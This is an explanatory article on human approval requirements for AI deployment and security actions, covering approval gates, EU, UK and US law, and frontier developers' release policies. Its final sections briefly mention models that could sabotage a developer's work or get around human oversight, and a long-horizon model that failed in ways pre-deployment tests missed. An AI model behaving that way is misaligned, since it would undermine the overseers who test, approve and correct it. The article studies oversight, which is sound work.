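# Human approval of AI model deployment and security decisions

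## What it means to require human approval

A human approval requirement stops a process at a set point until an authorised person says yes or no. That point is called an approval gate, and that person is the approver. Laws, company policies and security guidance use these requirements to control the release of artificial intelligence (AI) models and individual actions by automated systems, such as deleting a record or disabling an account.

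Suppose a company has just finished training a new model. Its employees may already be using it, which is known as internal deployment, but the public does not yet have access. Staff test whether the model could help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon, and write up the results. A senior executive reads them and decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with some functions switched off. The process takes days or weeks.

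Suppose a hospital's monitoring software reports at three in the morning that one computer has begun to encrypt the files on a shared drive, a common sign of an extortion attack. Cutting the computer off the network, which security teams call containment, would stop the spread. But it would also lock out the nurses who use that computer to look up prescriptions, so the software asks the analyst on duty to approve it. The analyst has a few minutes to decide.

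### The six parts of an approval requirement

A requirement for human approval has the same six parts for model deployment and security decisions: the event that triggers it, the evidence the approver sees, the person with authority to decide, the time allowed, what happens if nobody answers, and the record kept afterwards.

Much of the recent guidance on these parts concerns agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its current advice, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in May 2026, the same month that the cyber agencies of five countries issued joint security guidance on agents. IMDA's framework lists four kinds of trigger for approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as making a payment, unusual behaviour such as choosing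 a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price. IMDA recommends giving approvers a short, clear request that states the risk, because they struggle to decipher long logs. An organisation can also improve the record by requiring approvers to write a justification before they answer requests for high-risk actions.

In software design, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) similarly separates when a person steps in, who that person is, what form the exchange takes and which channel carries it. The deadline and what happens if nobody responds should also be specified separately, because together they can cause a request to be approved or rejected without anyone having made a decision.

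| Part | Releasing a model | Isolating a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company wants to offer a tested model to the public | Monitoring software detects mass encryption of files |
| Evidence | Test results, known weaknesses, planned safeguards | The alert, the computer's recent activity, what the ward uses it for |
| Authority | A senior executive or a committee | The analyst on duty or a manager on call |
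| Time allowed | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| If nobody answers | The model stays unreleased | The computer stays connected, unless a rule lets the software isolate it |
| Record | A signed decision with reasons | A log entry with the name, the time and the action |

The two cases differ most in the fifth row. If nobody answers a release request, the company loses time and perhaps customers, but the public faces no new risk from the model. An unanswered alert at the hospital lets the attacker keep going. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. This is sound advice when an agent tries to delete a database, but when the action would contain an attack, denying it lets the attack continue. The designer of a gate therefore has to decide whether a wrong action or a wrong delay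 would be worse, and set the default to avoid the worse mistake.

### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of human control usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before acting. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human over the loop, people set goals and limits and review overall results but don't decide on individual actions.

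In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort most cases by asking whether the system would still produce its result if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a gate and is therefore "in the loop". If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is a switch and is therefore "on the loop". This difference is easy to miss on older scales. The best-known, reproduced in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. At one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels. The hospital example supports their argument. If the analyst has fallen asleep, software that waits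 for approval leaves the computer connected, while software that acts in sixty seconds unless someone objects isolates it.

A payroll agent in IMDA's guidance is an example of control over the loop. Before each monthly run, the human resources director at the company Terminal 3 issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims qualify and how large the total bank transfer may be. The director approves these limits rather than each payment. Baum and Laux class such advance limits as a special form of on-the-loop control, provided that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. The separate term "over the loop" is still useful because a person who sets limits in advance cannot stop a particular payment later.

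One person can hold all these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. The car picks its own route, but the driver can override it. In an emergency, the car brakes before any driver could intervene, though the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" also depends on how the task is described. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, criticizes American military policy for this ambiguity and gives the example of cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping the right speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. DiNapoli would drop these terms and ask how much control people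 keep over the whole system. A more modest remedy is to name the action that requires approval. "The software cannot isolate a computer until the analyst confirms" is much more specific than "a human is in the loop."

DiNapoli's other objection, which is harder to resolve, is that the loop metaphor sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. An approval gate can be causally necessary for an action and still be worthless as a check. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which gave early definitions of weapons with humans in, on and out of the loop, counted some weapons with a human supervisor as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. Baum and Laux write that the right position in the chain of events is usually necessary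 for effective oversight, but that the person also needs the ability, information and authority to use it.

### Veto and advice, before and after

A binding veto carries the authority to stop an action, which advice does not. If a company's safety team recommends against releasing a model and an executive releases it anyway, the team took part in the decision but only the executive approved the release. Baum and Laux do not count a person who is only consulted as being in the loop.

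Organisations often split the roles on purpose. IMDA describes a system of agents at the accountancy firm PwC Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and the specialists who will rely on a draft must review and approve it. The split makes sense, but a reader told only that "the risk team reviewed the system" can't tell whether that team could have stopped anything.

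The timing of a review matters as much as the reviewer's authority. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) finds three common patterns in agent software. The agent may pause for approval before each action that could have serious consequences, act first and show the result for review, or run freely until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. Review counts as prior approval if a person can step in before the action takes effect, however long the action has to wait. For example, a bank that checks its automated loan decisions every Friday is using prior approval if it holds the week's decisions until the check is done. If it sends the letters on Monday, the Friday check can only improve the next week's decisions.

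*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares such arrangements in a system that recognises and logs the medicines a user takes. In one version, the user confirms each entry before the system saves it. In another, the system saves the entry immediately and offers an undo button. In a third, the system handles routine recognition and logging by itself. The undo button is a fair substitute for confirmation when an error affects only the log, but a poor one if a false entry has already led the user to skip a dose.

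### Reversibility and the size of the damage

The usual reason for requiring approval in advance, as in that example, is that the action is hard to undo, so a human decision is useful only beforehand. When people can easily reverse an action, they can let it happen and correct any mistakes. The second reason is the size of the possible damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) bases its case for oversight on both reasons, arguing that agents make seriously damaging or irreversible mistakes and that no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take.

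The default settings of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, apply these grounds. The agent may read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, run commands or send network requests.

The two grounds don't always apply together. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails do no harm. Wiping a large database can be a disaster, but it is only a nuisance if there is a backup. The opening examples also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from future use after release, but a company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. The analyst can easily reconnect the hospital computer after isolating it, though a nurse may have needed it in the meantime. The damage an attacker does while the analyst waits for approval may be irreversible. An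 action that sounds drastic can therefore need prior approval less than one that sounds routine.

### Where the practice comes from

Requiring a second person's consent is much older than AI. Under separation of duties, an ordinary rule in accounting, the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it, so fraud takes two people, and both have to miss a mistake for it to go through. The United States Air Force applies a stricter version to nuclear weapons. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that nobody acting alone can perform an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. It makes an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the weapon's security, because waiting for a second person can itself be dangerous.

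Change control is a related practice in software and machinery, where someone reviews a change before it goes live. IMDA applies this to agents because a small change to one agent can disrupt others that depend on it.

DiNapoli traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. Military officials later adopted the phrase, and by 2024 it appeared in American nuclear policy, which bars agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons roughly matches weapons with a human in the loop, and its category of operator-supervised weapons is closest to weapons with a human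 on the loop.

Mitchell and colleagues identify three traditions that are now combined in AI agents, each with a different role for the human. In aviation, an operator must prevent accidents. In weapons, a person must authorise serious actions. In machine learning, a person labels data or gives feedback for training, and may never approve anything, which is one reason the phrase causes so much confusion.

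Aviation also has an early example of engineers moving a decision away from the human. A ground proximity warning alerts pilots that they are about to fly into terrain, and the pilots decide how to respond. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes newer systems that take control of the aircraft if the pilot does not react.

### Two arguments and a difficulty

There are two main arguments for human approval. The accountability argument is that someone must answer for a serious decision, and a machine cannot. Human Rights Watch argued that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills a civilian, it is difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and impossible to punish the weapon. The response argument is that a person can recognise a bad decision and stop it in time.

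Holding someone responsible and stopping a bad action require different things, though people often confuse the two. To hold someone responsible, an organisation needs at least a named approver with real authority and a record of the decision. To stop a bad action, it needs an approver who is paying attention, understands the request and has time to refuse. An executive who signs every release form without reading it leaves a complete record but won't stop a bad release. Whether that signature makes the executive meaningfully accountable is a separate question.

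Both arguments are harder to sustain when agents make many requests quickly. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. An approver who spends two minutes on each request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. If a company's agents send 2,400 a day, it must hire nine more approvers, cut the time for each request to twelve seconds, or let most of the actions through without asking. Better automation does not obviously help, because the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

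## Where the law requires a human decision

Few laws require a person to approve each action of an automated system. More often, laws require an organisation to have someone who could intervene, or to offer human review to anyone who objects to a decision.

A bank clerk makes a good test case for these laws. A credit agency calculates a score for each loan applicant and sends it to the bank. The bank's software recommends refusing every applicant who scores below a fixed cutoff, but a refusal goes out only after the clerk clicks "confirm". The clerk spends about ten seconds on each case, looks only at the score, and has never rejected a recommendation. The clerk is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because the refusal requires the click. Whether the click legally counts as a human decision depends on which law applies.

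### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing (Annex III). Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

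Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the oversight rule, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
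- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require them to approve an output before it takes effect. An overseer can reverse an output only after the system has produced it, and can stop a system only while it is running.

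Article 14 does not require an approval gate for every high-risk system. It covers both software that ranks job applicants overnight and safety components that help run an electricity grid. A recruiter can look at a ranking before anyone acts on it, but a grid component that waited for approval might act too late to prevent a blackout. The Act therefore requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and it may conclude that its system needs an approval gate.

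The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources.

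These articles cover only some of the six parts of an approval requirement, namely who has authority and some of the evidence and records. They don't set a minimum review time, specify what happens if the overseer fails to respond, or require the logs to include the overseer's reasons.

The bank could therefore meet much of Article 26 without changing how often the clerk says no, provided the clerk has had training, understands the score and may override it. A bank that expects a decision every ten seconds, however, would struggle to argue that it gives the clerk the support needed for oversight. Neither article sets a minimum number of rejections, and a perfect record of agreement does not prove a breach. Article 26 also treats banks as meeting its monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

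The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness reduces the bias. Experiments are needed to test whether overseers with all five abilities catch more errors.

*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists fines for breaching these duties of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force or benefits office might face a much smaller fine than a company, or none.

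### Biometric matches and police searches

The Act does require prior approval for one kind of output, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU's legislators wrote this requirement explicitly, which is further evidence that the rest of Article 14 does not require prior approval.

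As with separation of duties in accounting, a mistake gets through only if both people miss it. The word "separately" matters because a second person who only countersigns the first person's conclusion adds little. Article 12 of the Act supports the check by requiring these systems' logs to identify the people who verified each result.

However, the check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A national parliament that finds the check too slow for its police can pass a law removing it, even though it is the strictest human approval rule in the Act and these are the most serious uses.

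Article 26(10) separately requires police to request authorisation when they use one of these systems on recorded material to look for a particular suspect. They must apply beforehand or within 48 hours to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

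The rule for live identification in public places is stricter. Article 5 of the AI Act requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use by police in advance. In urgent cases, police may begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

Authorising a search is different from confirming its result. A judge can decide that police are justified in searching a week of station footage for a suspect without knowing whether the system will pick out the right person. The two-person check, where it applies, covers the match. Article 26(10) also bars police from making a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the output of a search of recorded material. An officer therefore needs more than a match to arrest someone, though the article does not specify how much more.

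### When the EU duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are law but do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It said starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

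A high-risk system already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies for years. If the bank's scoring software goes into use before December 2027 and its design stays the same, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

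The Act's rule on live police identification has applied since 2 February 2025. For most other automated decisions about people in the EU, including the bank's, the main rule on human decisions currently comes from data protection law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan does. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object.

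An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The general rule requires human involvement before a decision is made, but these two exceptions let the organisation wait until afterwards and involve a human only if the person asks.

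Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a key. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk looks only at the score before clicking, so the bank would probably fail this test even if its rules allow the clerk to override the software.

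The Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the decision process in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

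The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. It was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

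Under the judgment, even if the bank called each of the clerk's clicks a human decision, the credit agency would already have made an Article 22 decision by producing a score that almost always determines the outcome. The agency would then need one of the three exceptions, even though it has no control over how long the clerk spends on a file.

The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. A clerk who follows the score every time clearly meets the test, but a loan officer who also reads payslips and departs from the score in one case out of five is much harder to classify. National courts and regulators have to look at what each lender does in practice.

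Article 22's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an applicant refused by an attentive loan officer has no right under Article 22 to contest the refusal. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by adding a person to the process. The cheapest way to try this is to add someone who does very little, and the tests for real influence exist to prevent that.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. EU legislators were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

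### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring.

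The clerk would probably fail this test too, since profiling determines every result. But the consequence is different because British law now generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The bank could therefore dismiss the clerk, automate every refusal and assign a trained reviewer to the applicants who complain.

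This might help applicants who ask for a review, because a careful reviewer with 50 complaints can give each one far more attention than the clerk can give each of thousands of routine cases. But people who don't know they can complain, or who give up, never reach a human. The law also does not fully define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count, so the test could become clearer or weaker without a new Act of Parliament.

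### Federal agencies and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Its broadest federal rules on human oversight of AI decisions are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum binds federal agencies and covers "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It does not cover national security systems.

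Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment that describes its purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and an agency that does not follow them must stop using the system for the high-impact purpose.

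A federal benefits office could have an arrangement similar to the bank's, with officials signing off on every refusal that a score recommended. The score would still be a principal basis for the decision, so the memorandum would still cover the system. Like the SCHUFA judgment, the American test depends on how much weight the output carries.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to the budget office and reassess it regularly. This gives the agency a named decision-maker and a record, but the agency grants its own exceptions, and the memorandum sets no fines.

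A stricter rule applies to health insurance in California. SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve treatment, so professionals need to review only the decisions that might hurt the patient. Because SB 1120 also specifies what the reviewer must consider, a reviewer who worked like the bank clerk would break the law.

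California's privacy regulations are broader, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027 when making significant decisions, such as hiring. When technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, consumers have a right to notice and, with some exceptions, to opt out. A business can avoid these rules through human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are clearer than the British term "meaningful", but neither sets a minimum review time.

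| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Before or after the act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Use of a high-risk system | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | Either; they must be able to step in | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) (from December 2027) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Two competent people, unless an exception applies | Before | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
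| AI Act, Article 26(10) (from December 2027) | Police search of recorded material for a suspect | A court or administrative authority | Before, or on a request within 48 hours | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person with real influence, unless an exception applies | Before; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
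| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A reviewer at the organisation | Usually after, on request | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| M-25-21 | An AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | Agency staff; the chief AI officer grants waivers | Both | No fine; the agency must stop the use |
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary | A licensed clinician | Before | Administrative penalties for each failure |

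### The proposed Manchester Compact

None of these rules binds countries to one another outside the EU. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, sets out a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

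The proposal has four parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

The Compact is still a proposal and binds nobody. The announcement contains no treaty text, duties or penalties, and names no body to enforce the principles. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are political commitments, so a government that signed one and then ignored it would risk criticism rather than legal action. States could agree to turn the principles into national law, but the announcement includes no such requirement.

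Even if the first principle were binding, it would not necessarily require human approval. The ability to notice a problem and step in is on-the-loop control, much like the capacity to intervene in Article 14. A government could accept the principle and still let an AI system act without human approval, or let a company release a model without a named person's consent.

The principle also depends on technical methods that may not exist. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is putting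 the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

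## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Each company follows a policy that it wrote and can change. None of the laws described so far requires a regulator to approve a release, although the American government began to intervene in 2026.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

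Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) governs the release of the company's Claude models. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy centres on a Risk Report, which describes what the models can do, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards the company uses and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A report passes through four steps:

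1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to approve the report. They also make the final decision on any release or development plans that depend on it.
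4. The two officers send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company.

The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the officers make it. Both bodies must approve the report beforehand only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In other cases the board could still use its ordinary power over the chief executive to reverse a decision, but the policy sets no waiting period before release for the board to consider it. The policy also does not specify what happens if the two officers disagree.

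Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so one approval can cover many models. When it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" release decisions and interprets the policy, including what "relevant" means.

Internal deployment gets a looser check. A Risk Report has to cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, either by sabotaging the company's work or by automating research. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic decides that a model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees may have been using the model for weeks before anyone outside the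 company hears of it. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

Outside reviewers can criticise a report but cannot block a release. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Under rules Anthropic added in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they normally finish after the two officers have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

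Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a weaker one in February 2026. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argues in the policy that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

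Anthropic now promises to delay only under certain conditions. One is clear evidence that it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and that no competitor will soon match it. Another is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause in other circumstances, but does not require it to.

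### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to an appendix to the April 2025 version, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the advisory group reviews both. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, which the board may reverse.

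The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the laws of California and the European Union. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI may not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. Including these conditions makes an approval record more useful, because a later reader can check whether any of them has come about. For the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees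 the process.

The newer framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and public release as separate stages. Researchers contain models in isolated test environments, and the company tests and closely monitors models its employees use and adds protections against misuse for public release.

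Both frameworks depend on the staff who test models and write the reports, because an advisory group needs good evidence to give good advice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Safety cases at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, uses safety cases to decide whether to release models with certain dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Under the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff prepare one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.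 The framework assigns this decision to company bodies rather than to a named officer, so outsiders cannot tell who would be responsible for a bad decision.

That version also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the capability levels for automating AI research. Of the three companies' written policies, this one comes closest to requiring the same review for internal and public use, though only for one kind of risk.

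| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Company specialists | Staff who test models and build safeguards | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who advises | Other employees and usually outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group and sometimes outside experts | Company specialists |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A company governance body |
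| Who can overrule | The board; in marginal-risk cases the board and the Trust must also approve | The board | Not specified |
| Internal deployment | Reports cover the riskiest models, sometimes after use begins | Safeguards during development at the Critical threshold; limited coverage otherwise | Safety case for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research levels |

### When the tests do not settle the question

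Tests often cannot show whether a model is dangerous, although these procedures assume that they can. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

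When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. OpenAI has likewise treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also regards a single round of tests as showing the least a model can do, since better tools and prompts may later draw out more. Doubt leads both companies to use stronger safeguards, but it does not by itself stop a release. An executive still has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

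### Restrictions and pauses in 2026

Anthropic imposed its first major restriction of the year in April, when it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Limiting who may use a model, or what it will do for them, allows time to build protections.

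In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to a model that some employees could use but the public could not. The model could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company could pause access and use the failures to design new tests because use was limited and reversible, but the episode also shows that a model can pass the tests and still be unsafe for employees to use.

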